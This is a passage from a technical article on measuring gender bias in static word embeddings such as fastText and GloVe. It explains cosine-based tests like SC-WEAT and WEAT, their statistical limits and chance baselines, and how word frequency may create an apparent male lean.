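# Gender bias in fastText and other static word embeddings: how widespread it is and what it does to systems built on them

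## How static word embeddings are made and how gender association is measured

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called its vector. An algorithm learns the vectors from a large body of text, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so software can compare words by arithmetic. The three methods that dominate the literature are word2vec (Google, 2013), GloVe (Stanford University) and fastText (Facebook). Programmers have used these tables in web search, document ranking, sentiment analysis and CV parsing. The embeddings are called static because a word's vector is the same in every sentence, whereas newer language models compute a new vector each time the word appears. For example, "Apple" has the same static vector whether the sentence is about a company or a pie.

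The text used to train word embeddings is written by people and carries their habits of writing about women and men. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in a popular set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News, "nurse" and "receptionist" were among the occupations nearest to "she", and "captain" and "architect" were among those nearest to "he". Researchers call this gender bias. How much of the vocabulary leans toward one gender is a separate question from whether a system built on the vectors treats women and men differently. The answers to both depend on how the vectors are made and what exactly a researcher computes from them.

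### Vectors and the angle between them

If each word had only two numbers, one could draw it as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Real embeddings mostly use 300 numbers per word, which nobody can draw, but the geometry works the same way. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line is the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so only direction counts. The arrows (2, 1) and (4, 2) point the same way and have a cosine of 1. The arrows (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Arrows that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

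A single cosine similarity means little by itself. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the paper that introduced the best-known bias test, concedes that such similarities "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". "Nurse" has some similarity to both "man" and "woman", since all three words concern people. Researchers therefore look at the difference between the two similarities.

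Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The arrow from "woman" to "man" runs roughly parallel to the arrow from "queen" to "king", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to …" by addition and subtraction. A program that does the same arithmetic with the Google News vectors completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker".

### How the algorithms learn from company

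The form of word2vec that matters most here is skip-gram with negative sampling. The algorithm moves through the text one word at a time and learns to tell the word's real neighbours from words drawn at random. Each word has two vectors, one for its appearances as the central word and one for its appearances as a neighbour. The inner product of the two serves as a score s(w, c) for how well word w and neighbour c go together. For each real pair the algorithm draws a few random words n from the vocabulary and adjusts the vectors to make this quantity small:

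log(1 + e^(−s(w, c))) + Σ log(1 + e^(s(w, n)))

The first term shrinks as the score of the real pair rises, and the second shrinks as the scores of the random pairs fall. In the sentence "the nurse adjusted her mask", training raises the score of "nurse" and "her" and lowers the score of "nurse" and a randomly drawn word such as "gravel". Training repeats this step across the text, making billions of small adjustments until the vectors settle. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced negative sampling and also recommends skipping many occurrences of very common words, which speeds up training and improves the vectors of uncommon ones. A related method, continuous bag of words (CBOW), instead predicts the central word from the average of its neighbours' vectors.

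No step in this procedure specifically involves gender. "Nurse" moves closer to "she" if the two words have similar neighbours, even if they don't appear side by side. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave the expected gender unsaid. A count of adjacent words would therefore associate nursing with men, but the embedding still places "nurse" nearer the female words because it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

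GloVe first counts how often each pair of words occurs together within a window of text, then fits vectors whose inner products match the logarithms of those counts. Like skip-gram, it produces vectors that compress statistics about which words occur together. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) builds on Levy and Goldberg's earlier proof that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorises a table of co-occurrence statistics, which means that it finds two smaller tables whose product approximates the original. For skip-gram, the entries in the original table are pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus a constant. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. For GloVe, the entries are logarithms of the plain counts.

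### fastText and the parts of words

Word2vec and GloVe treat "child" and "childish" as two unrelated entries, and whatever the algorithm learns about one does nothing for the other. That wastes information, above all in languages such as Finnish or Turkish, where one noun or verb takes dozens of forms and many of them hardly ever appear. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, the paper behind fastText, kept skip-gram and changed the scoring formula. They put a mark at each end of the word, < and >, cut the result into every run of three to six characters, and add the whole word as one further piece. Each piece g has its own vector z(g), and the score of word w with neighbour c is a sum over the set G(w) of the word's pieces:

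s(w, c) = Σ z(g) · v(c), for every g in G(w)

In fastText, a word's vector is the sum of the vectors of its pieces. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the three-character pieces of "where" as `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, plus the special piece `<where>`.

Under the same rule, the three-character pieces of "childish" are <ch, chi, hil, ild, ldi, dis, ish and sh>, and the longer pieces bring the total to 26, plus the whole word. "Child" has 14 such pieces, ten of which, including <child, also occur in "childish". "Boyish" and "girlish" share the suffix pieces ish, sh> and ish> with it. The designers wanted this kind of overlap. But the rule uses only spelling, so "childish" also shares six of the ten pieces in "dish". The model has to learn during training which pieces carry meaning, and having a piece for the whole word helps it do so.

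"Male" shares six of its ten pieces with "female", and "man" shares three of its six with "woman", so a fastText model with subwords builds the words that researchers use as opposite poles partly from the same pieces. Words like "German" also contain the pieces man and man>, but this does not necessarily make their vectors masculine, since "woman" contains the same pieces and training can offset them through the whole-word piece. Still, a word's gender association in subword vectors can come from its spelling as well as from the words that appear near it, whereas spelling has no such effect in word2vec or GloVe.

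Subwords seem to matter less for meaning than for grammar. In tests by Bojanowski and colleagues on English analogies, adding subwords to plain skip-gram raised accuracy on grammatical analogies from 70.1% to 74.9%, while accuracy on analogies of meaning fell from 78.5% to 77.8%. The clearest gain is for rare words and for words absent from the training text, which fastText can still represent by adding up the vectors of their subwords.

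### The English Common Crawl vectors

Most people who use such vectors download a finished table instead of training their own. For English fastText, the usual table was trained on Common Crawl, a web-wide collection of pages, as it stood in May 2017. fastText's download page, *English word vectors*, describes it as 2 million word vectors trained on 600 billion tokens (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark). Each vector has 300 numbers. The first line of the file gives the size of the vocabulary and of the vectors. The words follow in order from most to least frequent, so a researcher can get the thousand most frequent words by taking the first thousand entries. The entries are case-sensitive, so "Apple" and "apple" have separate vectors.

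The table comes in two versions. Only crawl-300d-2M-subword includes subword information, which reflects how words are spelled. A "fastText vector" from the other file, crawl-300d-2M.vec, therefore lacks the feature fastText is best known for.

Nor did Facebook train these vectors with the skip-gram model of the 2016 paper. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, who produced the release, used CBOW, and they gave neighbours different weights according to their position in the window. They also merged frequent phrases such as "New York" into single tokens and deleted duplicate sentences, which they found very important for web text. They put the Common Crawl text at 630 billion words, a little above the figure on the download page. Their subword formula differs too. Each word keeps a full vector of its own, to which they add the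 average of the vectors of its pieces:

vector of w = v(w) + (1/|N|) Σ x(n), for every piece n in the set N

Averaging gives spelling less influence than a plain sum does, because the thirty pieces of a long word contribute no more in total than the five pieces of a short one.

The most detailed count of gender association in these vectors is by Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*. They describe their fastText table as having 300 dimensions and 2 million cased words, trained on 600 billion tokens of Common Crawl from May 2017. Both fastText files fit that description, so it is unclear whether shared spelling contributes to their fastText figures, and anyone repeating the count should run both. They compare this table with the largest GloVe release, which has 2.2 million words and was trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl up to 2014. The two tables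 differ in training method and date, so a gap between them has at least two possible causes.

Researchers who study languages other than English usually use a different fastText release, *Word vectors for 157 languages*. Its vectors were trained on Common Crawl and Wikipedia together, also using CBOW with 300 numbers per word, but with subword pieces of exactly five characters. Results from that release do not necessarily apply to the English one.

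### What counts as bias, and what counts as harm

"Aunt" lies closer to "woman" than to "man" in any sensible embedding, because being female is part of what the word means. This is called definitional gender. "Nurse" has no gender in its definition, and its closeness to "woman" reflects a stereotype, the actual share of nurses who are women, or both. When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers for examples of each kind, the workers gave "waitress" and "menswear" as gendered by definition, and "sewing" and "football" as stereotypes.

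The direction from "he" to "she" does not separate definitional gender words from stereotypical ones. Classifying a word as female when it lies closer to "she" than to "he" matches crowd workers' judgments on 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. To separate gender-specific words from neutral ones, Bolukbasi and colleagues had to use another direction, learned from labelled examples. Any count of "gender-associated words" that omits this step groups "aunt" and "Margaret" with "nurse", though only "nurse" is an obvious candidate for bias.

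Measures of bias can also be divided into intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic measure uses only the vectors, computing similarities between words from chosen lists. An extrinsic measure tests a complete system that uses the vectors, for example by checking whether a program that assigns biographies to occupations makes more mistakes about women than about men. Intrinsic measures need no system and no labelled test data, which probably explains why there are so many of them. However, an intrinsic score is evidence only about the vectors unless someone shows that it predicts how a system behaves.

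A system can do harm by portrayal, when its output depicts a group in a demeaning or narrowing way. The "homemaker" analogy would be an instance if a product showed it to users. A system can also do harm by unequal allocation, when it distributes something of value, such as interviews or visibility, differently to women and men. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a search for computer science PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory holds 127 nearly identical student pages. If the vectors for computing terms are closer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine that uses them could rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages differ only in the name. The mechanism is plausible, but the example is hypothetical because they did not run such a search engine.

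### The single-word test

The measure behind most of the vocabulary counts is the Single-Category Word Embedding Association Test, SC-WEAT. For a word w, a female list A and a male list B, Caliskan and colleagues compute:

d = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / [standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B]

A positive d means that w leans female and a negative d that it leans male. They require at least eight words in each list and use these:

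- Female: female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister
- Male: male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother

They label effect sizes using the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Suppose a word has a mean similarity of 0.32 to the female list and 0.27 to the male list, and the sixteen similarities have a standard deviation of 0.06. Then d = 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.83, a large effect. A second word whose two means differ by only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.012, also has d = 0.01 / 0.012 = 0.83. The first word's gap is five times as wide, but both words get the same score. The effect size measures the gap relative to the spread of the similarities, not its absolute size, so a very small gap can produce a large effect size.

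The value of d also cannot exceed 2. Suppose all eight female similarities are 0.32 and all eight male ones are 0.27. Every value is then 0.025 from the overall mean of 0.295, so the standard deviation is 0.025, half the gap between the groups, and d = 0.05 / 0.025 = 2. For a gap of any size, scatter within either list increases the standard deviation and lowers d. (The limit is 1.94 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by fifteen instead of sixteen.) Cohen's own d divides by the scatter within the groups and has no upper limit, so his labels fit this formula only approximately.

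A "large" effect size can still fall short of statistical significance. In an ordinary t-test comparing eight similarities with eight others, a word at d = 0.83 would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Caliskan and colleagues compute p-values and require p below 0.05 when they select words for some of their analyses, but they do not apply this filter when they count words by effect size.

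### Tests on groups of words, directions and raw counts

SC-WEAT descends from a test for groups of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in the journal *Science* in 2017, modelled the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, on a psychological test that times how fast people pair concepts. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, for example career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, for example male and female terms. Each target word first receives its own association:

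s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / [standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y]

To test significance, Bryson and her co-authors divide the pooled target words into two equal halves in every possible way and find the share of divisions that produce a larger difference than the real one. The effect size cannot exceed 2, for the same reason as before, so their 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words is close to the maximum. They warn that their figures can't be compared directly with those from human subjects, because the "subjects" here are words.

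WEAT compares two sets of words by how much closer each is to male words than to female words. A high score for career against family words can therefore occur even when both sets lean male, if one leans more than the other. Only the single-word scores show whether that is the case.

Another approach looks for gender as a direction in the space. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs (she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy, female–male) and subtracted one vector from the other in each. They needed several pairs because single words are messy: "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. If gender were one clean ingredient, the ten differences would be parallel. They are not, but one direction accounts for far more of their variation than any other, and this first principal component g, scaled to length one, serves as the gender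 direction. The score of a word is its projection:

projection of w = w · g

With word vectors also scaled to length one, this equals cos(w, g). Researchers have used the same projection to subtract gender from vectors. To sum up a whole set N of words that ought to be neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues average the absolute values:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is, and with c = 1 the measure is the plain average of the words' absolute cosines with the gender direction. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" reports an average of 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors and takes this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so 0.08 is not far above chance. Which occupations fall at the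 male and female ends is stronger evidence of stereotyping than the size of this average.

The projection is also closely related to SC-WEAT. When all vectors have length one, the numerator of SC-WEAT equals the inner product of w with the difference between the average female and average male vectors. That difference is another gender direction, made from word lists instead of pairs. Some researchers use only the numerator, which is a difference of means, as Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) do in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. By this measure, the two words in the worked example score 0.05 and 0.01, so they no longer look alike.

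Valentini and colleagues set beside it a measure that needs no vectors at all. It starts from the PMI of word x with each list, where P(x, A) is the probability that x occurs within a fixed window of some word in A:

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [P(x, A) / (P(x) P(A))] − log [P(x, B) / (P(x) P(B))]

The frequency of x itself appears in both terms and cancels. What remains is

log [P(x|A) / P(x|B)]

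This measure is the logarithm of how many times more likely x is to appear near female words than near male words. If "nurse" accounts for 4 of every 10,000 words near female words and 1 of every 10,000 near male words, the ratio is 4 and the score is its natural logarithm, 1.39. Unlike d, this score is easy to interpret. However, the measure counts only words that appear near each other, so it misses associations through synonyms, and it is noisy for rare words. It also requires the original text, so a downloaded fastText file is not enough to compute it.

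*An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2022) applied four bias measures, chosen from a survey of 37 publications, to 15 published embeddings. fastText was the least biased of the three methods in 8 of 12 comparisons, so how the methods rank can depend on the measure and setting.

### The choice of word lists

All of these scores depend on which words researchers choose to represent "female" and "male". Ethayarajh and colleagues showed this by running WEAT with a single word in each set. With "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words, "door" comes out as more male than "curtain", but with "man" and "woman" it comes out as more female. Both results have an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0. With one target word on each side, the effect size is 2 or −2 for any pair of words, because the standard deviation is always exactly half the difference between the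 two associations.

Lists of eight guard against the worst of this, because no single odd word decides the outcome. They do not remove the dependence. Valentini and colleagues, who used the same sixteen words as SC-WEAT, counted them in an English Wikipedia corpus of about 1.7 billion tokens:

| Female word | Occurrences | Male word | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 3,517,570 | he | 11,815,189 |
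| her | 3,720,408 | him | 1,811,552 |
| hers | 5,706 | his | 9,603,118 |
| woman | 236,954 | man | 443,881 |
| girl | 141,616 | boy | 124,326 |
| daughter | 294,043 | son | 541,828 |
| sister | 179,511 | brother | 287,544 |
| female | 282,159 | male | 181,471 |

The mean weights every word equally, so "hers" counts as much as "she" although it is some 600 times rarer. The male words together occur about three times as often as the female ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, with one attribute word per gender, WEAT gives a perfectly neutral word a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent, because the length of a vector grows with the frequency of its word and cosine similarity divides by length. They thought this condition would mostly not cause problems for gender, since pairs like "boy" and "girl" have similar frequencies. The table shows similar frequencies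 for "boy" and "girl", but not for the male and female pronouns.

For these reasons, they argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) repeats this caution next to the standard formula. But the proof concerns very small sets and does not establish how large the error is with eight words on each side.

Their alternative is the relational inner product association, RIPA. Take a set of ordered pairs such as man–woman, subtract within each pair, and let b be the first principal component of the differences, exactly as for the gender direction. The score of a word is

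RIPA(w) = w · b

with the vector w left at its original length. That last detail separates it from the usual projection, in which researchers first shrink every vector to length one. Because skip-gram and GloVe factorise a table of co-occurrence statistics, Ethayarajh and colleagues can translate the score back into those statistics and ask whether a word is more gendered in the vectors than in the text. For most words, they found, skip-gram on average adds nothing. For stereotyped words such as "nurse", and for definitional ones such as "queen", it amplifies the association. The translation presupposes a model that factorises such a table, and the fastText release, with CBOW, position weights and optional subwords, would need an argument of its own.

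RIPA also depends on the choice of words, because it needs them in pairs. "Man" and "woman" pair naturally, but "hers" has no exact partner in the male list, where "his" corresponds to both "her" and "hers". *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that the pairing can change the scores significantly. It reports the minimum, median and maximum RIPA across every pairing of its feminine and masculine words. Reporting results this way would improve most of the literature on the other measures too.

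## What share of the vocabulary is associated with one gender

Caliskan and colleagues ran SC-WEAT on the most frequent entries in the English fastText and GloVe tables, with cut-offs at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 words. They counted a word as leaning male if its d was below zero and as leaning female if it was above zero, however small the value. The numbers of male-leaning words were:

| Most frequent words | fastText | GloVe |
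|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 (83%) | 93 (93%) |
| 1,000 | 651 (65%) | 774 (77%) |
| 10,000 | 5,764 (58%) | 6,497 (65%) |
| 100,000 | 56,603 (57%) | 54,967 (55%) |

The remaining words lean female. Other writers usually quote 77%, which appears in the abstract without a reference to its source table. That figure is for GloVe, and the corresponding figure for fastText is 65%.

Each range in the table includes the ones above it, so subtracting each row from the next gives figures for separate ranges. In fastText, 83% of the 100 most frequent words lean male, compared with 63% of those ranked 101 to 1,000, 57% of those ranked 1,001 to 10,000, and 56% of the rest. Most of the decline happens within the first thousand words, and nearly all of it within the first ten thousand. In GloVe, the share keeps falling across the same ranges, from 93% to 76%, 64% and 54%. Part of this pattern may come from how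 the measure responds to word frequency rather than from what people write about men and women.

Caliskan and colleagues describe fastText as less biased than GloVe and suggest that the representation of women online improved between 2014, when GloVe's training text ends, and 2017. Their counts show less bias in fastText only up to the 10,000 most frequent words. In the top 100,000, fastText has 1,636 more male-leaning words than GloVe. The algorithms also differ, so even a consistent gap would not show that the text had changed.

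They concentrated on frequent words because they expected these to have the most influence on systems that use the vectors. They argue that if one gender is more associated with frequent words, it will also be overrepresented in what those systems produce. Counting the words associated with each gender does not test this prediction.

The 100,000 most frequent entries are only 5% of fastText's 2 million. Caliskan and colleagues write that the full vocabulary also leans male, but their tables cover only the top 100,000. Some of these entries are not ordinary words. The GloVe entries with a clear male lean include "1500", "St." and the pound sign.

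### How strongly the words lean

A word with a d of −0.01 adds as much to the 65% as a word with a d of −1.5. Caliskan and colleagues therefore also counted the words that pass Cohen's thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, separately for each gender. Adding the female and male counts gives the share of words that lean at least that strongly in either direction:

| Most frequent words | fastText: above 0.2 | above 0.5 | above 0.8 | GloVe: above 0.2 | above 0.5 | above 0.8 |
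|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 9% | 5% | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 21% | 7% | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 35% | 16% | 74% | 39% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 78% | 49% | 28% | 78% | 48% | 26% |

The most common words mostly lean male, but weakly. Among the 100,000 most frequent words, the split between male and female is more even, and a larger share of words leans strongly toward one gender. In fastText, 12,178 of those words have a large female association and 15,398 have a large male one.

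The two tables also differ much more in the direction of their gender associations than in the strength. In each, 66 of the 1,000 most frequent words have a d beyond 0.8, but GloVe has 49 male and 17 female words in this group, while fastText has 39 male and 27 female.

Of the 651 male-leaning words in fastText's top 1,000, 240 have effect sizes within 0.2 of zero, which is negligible by Cohen's labels. Another 274 have a small effect, 98 a medium one and 39 a large one. So 65% of the 1,000 most frequent words lean male, but only 4% lean male strongly. The corresponding figures for GloVe are 77% and 5%.

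The percentages in the original tables are easy to misread. The 59% beside the 39 strongly male fastText words is their share of the 66 strongly gendered words, not of all 1,000 words. The 66% beside the 15,398 strongly male words in fastText's top 100,000 is a misprint, since 15,398 out of 27,576 strongly gendered words is 56%. The female share, 44%, is correct.

### What chance alone would produce

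The 28% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many words would pass the same threshold if gender played no part. Caliskan and colleagues give no such baseline, so the one below is an original calculation.

Take the sixteen similarities of any word and ignore which gender list each one belongs to. There are 12,870 ways to deal them into two groups of eight, and each way gives a value of d. These values average zero. To find how widely they spread, let S be the standard deviation of the sixteen similarities, calculated by dividing by fifteen. When eight values come at random from sixteen, their mean has a variance of

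(S²/8) × (1 − 8/16) = S²/16

If one group's mean is too high, the other's is too low by the same amount, so the gap between the groups is twice the error of either one. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four:

variance of the gap = 4 × S²/16 = S²/4

The gap therefore has a standard deviation of S/2. Since d is the gap divided by S, d has a standard deviation of 0.5, whatever the sixteen similarities are. (It is 0.52 if the formula divides by sixteen instead of fifteen.) Cohen's three thresholds are then 0.4, 1 and 1.6 standard deviations from zero. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, about 69% of words would pass 0.2 by chance, 32% would pass 0.5 and 11% would pass 0.8.

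fastText's top 100,000 words exceed this baseline, with 78%, 49% and 28%. At the highest threshold there are about two and a half times as many words as chance would produce, an excess of some 17,000. The top 10,000 are only a little above the baseline, at 70%, 35% and 16%. The top 1,000 are below it at every threshold, with 59%, 21% and 7%. The words with the larger male majority are thus the ones whose associations are weaker than a random deal would make them.

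The result is probably below chance because the gender lists are nearly matched pairs, such as "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "she" and "he", rather than a random split. Each list has three pronouns and five other words. A common word might have a similarity of 0.50 to every pronoun and 0.20 to every other word in the lists. A random split often puts four pronouns in one group and two in the other, which gives a d of about 0.5 although gender has nothing to do with it. The real lists have three pronouns each, so the difference between pronouns and other words doesn't affect the gap between the two lists' averages. It still increases the standard deviation, which makes d small. If the common word were 0.03 closer to every female word, its d would be only 0.2. Without the difference between pronouns and other words, the same 0.03 would give the maximum d of 2.

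The same mechanism may explain why a threshold on d seems to miss some words that are male by definition. The appendix to the paper lists the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with a male d of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. The list includes "he" and "man" but not "his", "him", "son", "brother", "boy" or "male", although all six belong to the male word list that defines the measure. "Son" is presumably close to "daughter" and "sister" as well as to "brother", so its similarities vary a great deal within both the male and the female word lists, which keeps its d low.

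Matched pairs make the baseline too high, but the resemblance among the female words and among the male words makes it too low. Even a random vector will point slightly to one side of the gender direction, so its similarities to most of the female words will rise or fall together. Randomly reassigning the words to two lists breaks up these groups and therefore underestimates how often a large d arises by chance. Some of the excess in the top 100,000 may therefore be accidental. A better baseline would keep the structure of the lists, for example by running the same test with eight matched pairs unrelated to gender.

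Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, raise a similar objection to WEAT, the test for groups of words. They generated data from a model without the bias in question and easily obtained results like the published ones. They attribute the false confidence partly to averaging similarities and then treating each average as a single data point. They propose a statistical model that keeps the individual similarities and estimates the uncertainty at each level, and they add neutral word lists as controls. They applied it to Google, GloVe and Reddit vectors, not fastText, but SC-WEAT also reduces sixteen similarities to two averages.

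### Why direction and strength come apart

A small shift in every word's score can produce a large majority on one side. If the values of d follow a bell curve with the chance standard deviation of 0.5, but centred on −0.1 instead of zero, 58% of words lean male, while the share beyond 0.8 in either direction rises only from 11% to 12%. If the standard deviation is halved to 0.25 with the same centre, the male share rises to 66% and almost no word passes 0.8. The average lean toward men is the same in both cases, and the male share is larger in the second only because the scores are closer to that average.

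In fastText, the male share seems to drop from 65% in the top 1,000 words to 57% in the top 100,000 mainly because the scores of less common words are more spread out. The average lean is almost the same in the two ranges. If the scores in each range roughly follow a bell curve, the published counts imply an average d of about −0.14 in the top 1,000 and −0.12 in the top 100,000, with standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.7. This is again a rough, original calculation. In GloVe, the average itself moves closer to zero, from about −0.3 to −0.1.

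This makes the male share a poor measure of how strongly a vocabulary leans toward one gender. The share can rise because words moved toward the male list or because they moved closer to zero, and the second change would normally count as a reduction in bias. Papers that report this share should also report the mean and standard deviation of d.

### The same count on five newer models

Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, of the University of Victoria in Canada, repeated the count on newer embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BGE-M3). They reported the results in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2025 I-SPAN symposium. Chuthamsatid (2025) had presented them that March in a poster with the same title. Potka's doctoral dissertation, *Three Ethical Dimensions of AI* (2025), has the fullest tables.

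These models compute a vector for whatever text they receive, so they are not static embeddings, and developers design them mainly for sentences and passages. Chuthamsatid and his co-authors gave them single words to get one vector per word, which let them use the same formula and the same sixteen gender words. The first four columns below give the share of words that lean male, and the last gives the share of the top 100,000 words with a d beyond 0.8 in either direction. All the figures are calculated from the counts in Potka's dissertation.

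| Model | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 | Beyond 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 83% | 80% | 81% | 86% | 29% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 69% | 72% | 70% | 71% | 44% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 79% | 71% | 66% | 67% | 32% |
| BGE-M3 | 86% | 79% | 60% | 46% | 25% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 38% | 36% | 33% | 37% | 27% |

Four of the five models lean male in the first three ranges. OpenAI's model leans female in every range, for 62% to 67% of words, and Chuthamsatid and colleagues offer no explanation. BGE-M3's lean in the widest range is uncertain because the sources contradict themselves. In both the paper and the dissertation, the text and chart give 54% of the top 100,000 words as male-leaning, but the tables list 53,631 female-leaning words and 46,369 male-leaning ones. For the top 10,000, the figure is 66% in the chart and 60%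 in the table. Until someone reruns the test, BGE-M3 can safely be said to lean male only among the more frequent words, while the other three lean male in every range.

The word lists also differ from those of Caliskan and colleagues. The Victoria team took its words from GloVe's frequency ranking but removed stopwords (very common function words such as "the" and "of"), anything with a digit, and words shorter than three letters, then made sure the sixteen gender words were included. These changes affect almost all of the top 100 but less of the top 100,000, so only the wider ranges can be compared with fastText, and only loosely.

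The formula and the sixteen gender words do not by themselves force a male majority, since they give a female one with OpenAI's model. But across five models tested on the same 100,000 words, the male share ranged from 37% to 86%. The models would probably agree much more closely if the share measured how far English as a whole centres on men. The result depends heavily on the choice of model, so a figure from one model should not be taken to describe "the language of the internet".

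The strength of the association varies less between models than its direction. Among the top 100,000 words in the OpenAI model, 79% exceed 0.2, 50% exceed 0.5 and 27% exceed 0.8. The figures for fastText are 78%, 49% and 28%, even though most of its words lean toward the opposite gender. BGE-M3 and GloVe are almost as close to these figures. Such different models are unlikely to have absorbed the same amount of gender bias, so a good part of these shares probably comes from the formula and the structure of the word lists, which all four have in common.

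Potka concludes that modern embeddings amplify stereotypical associations. Google's model fits this conclusion, with 44% of its words beyond 0.8, but the shares for OpenAI's model and BGE-M3 are no larger than fastText's. The ranking also depends on the measure. Microsoft's model has the largest male majority of the five, but Google's has a greater number of strongly male words, 34,546 compared with 26,358.

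### What a "biased share of the vocabulary" can mean

In fastText, 65% of the 1,000 most common words and 57% of the top 100,000 lean male, compared with 50% for an even split. The share of words strongly associated with one gender is 7% in the top 1,000 and 28% in the top 100,000, compared with roughly 11% expected by chance. Only 4% of the top 1,000 lean strongly male, so the 65% figure should not be read as the share of common words with a strong male bias.

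These counts include personal names and words that are gendered by definition, so they don't measure the share of words that carry a stereotype. When Caliskan and colleagues grouped the clearly female GloVe words into eleven clusters, one consisted mostly of women's names. A count of stereotypes would have to exclude such words and use a stricter effect-size threshold than 0.8, because an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value below 0.05 only when d reaches about 1. Even then, about 5,000 of 100,000 words would pass by chance.

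## Whether word frequency creates the apparent male lean

In both fastText and GloVe, the male majority is largest among the most common words and shrinks as words become rarer. Caliskan and colleagues interpret this as a "masculine default", by which they mean that English text on the internet consists mainly of content and contexts related to men. Word frequency is another possible explanation. "He" is often much more common than "she", and if vectors reflect how common words are, other common words may end up near "he" for that reason alone. Caliskan and colleagues mention earlier research on frequency but do not control for how common their sixteen gender words are.

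### Shuffling Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues tested this with the same sixteen words and a difference of means, which is SC-WEAT without the division. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so a word that leans male on one measure also leans male on the other. Their results are therefore directly relevant to the shares of male-leaning words.

They began with two published sets of word vectors. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, the 3,200 or so most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News word2vec vectors, only the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male, and less frequent words leaned slightly female.

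Next they trained their own skip-gram and GloVe vectors on an April 2021 copy of English Wikipedia, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. They kept the 222,144 words that occur at least 100 times. Frequent words again leaned male with both methods. The PMI measure, which they computed from co-occurrence counts in the same text, showed no such trend, and every frequency band leaned only slightly male.

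Frequent words could still have real but indirect associations with men that the embeddings pick up and the co-occurrence counts miss. To rule this out, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random and trained new vectors on the result. "He" was as common as before, but "battle" now appeared near it only as often as chance would predict. No word in a shuffled text has a real gender association, so a sound measure should score every word close to zero. They averaged each word's scores over five separate shuffles.

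The male lean still appeared in both skip-gram and GloVe. It grew with word frequency and was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. Nearly 12,000 words are that common in Wikipedia, so the affected range includes both the top 1,000 and the top 10,000 words by frequency. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram.

PMI again showed no trend with frequency, but it still skewed slightly male at every frequency. So the skew in the real text is not evidence of an association either. Valentini and colleagues suggest that both kinds of measure reflect the higher frequency of the male words.

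### How frequency gets into the vectors

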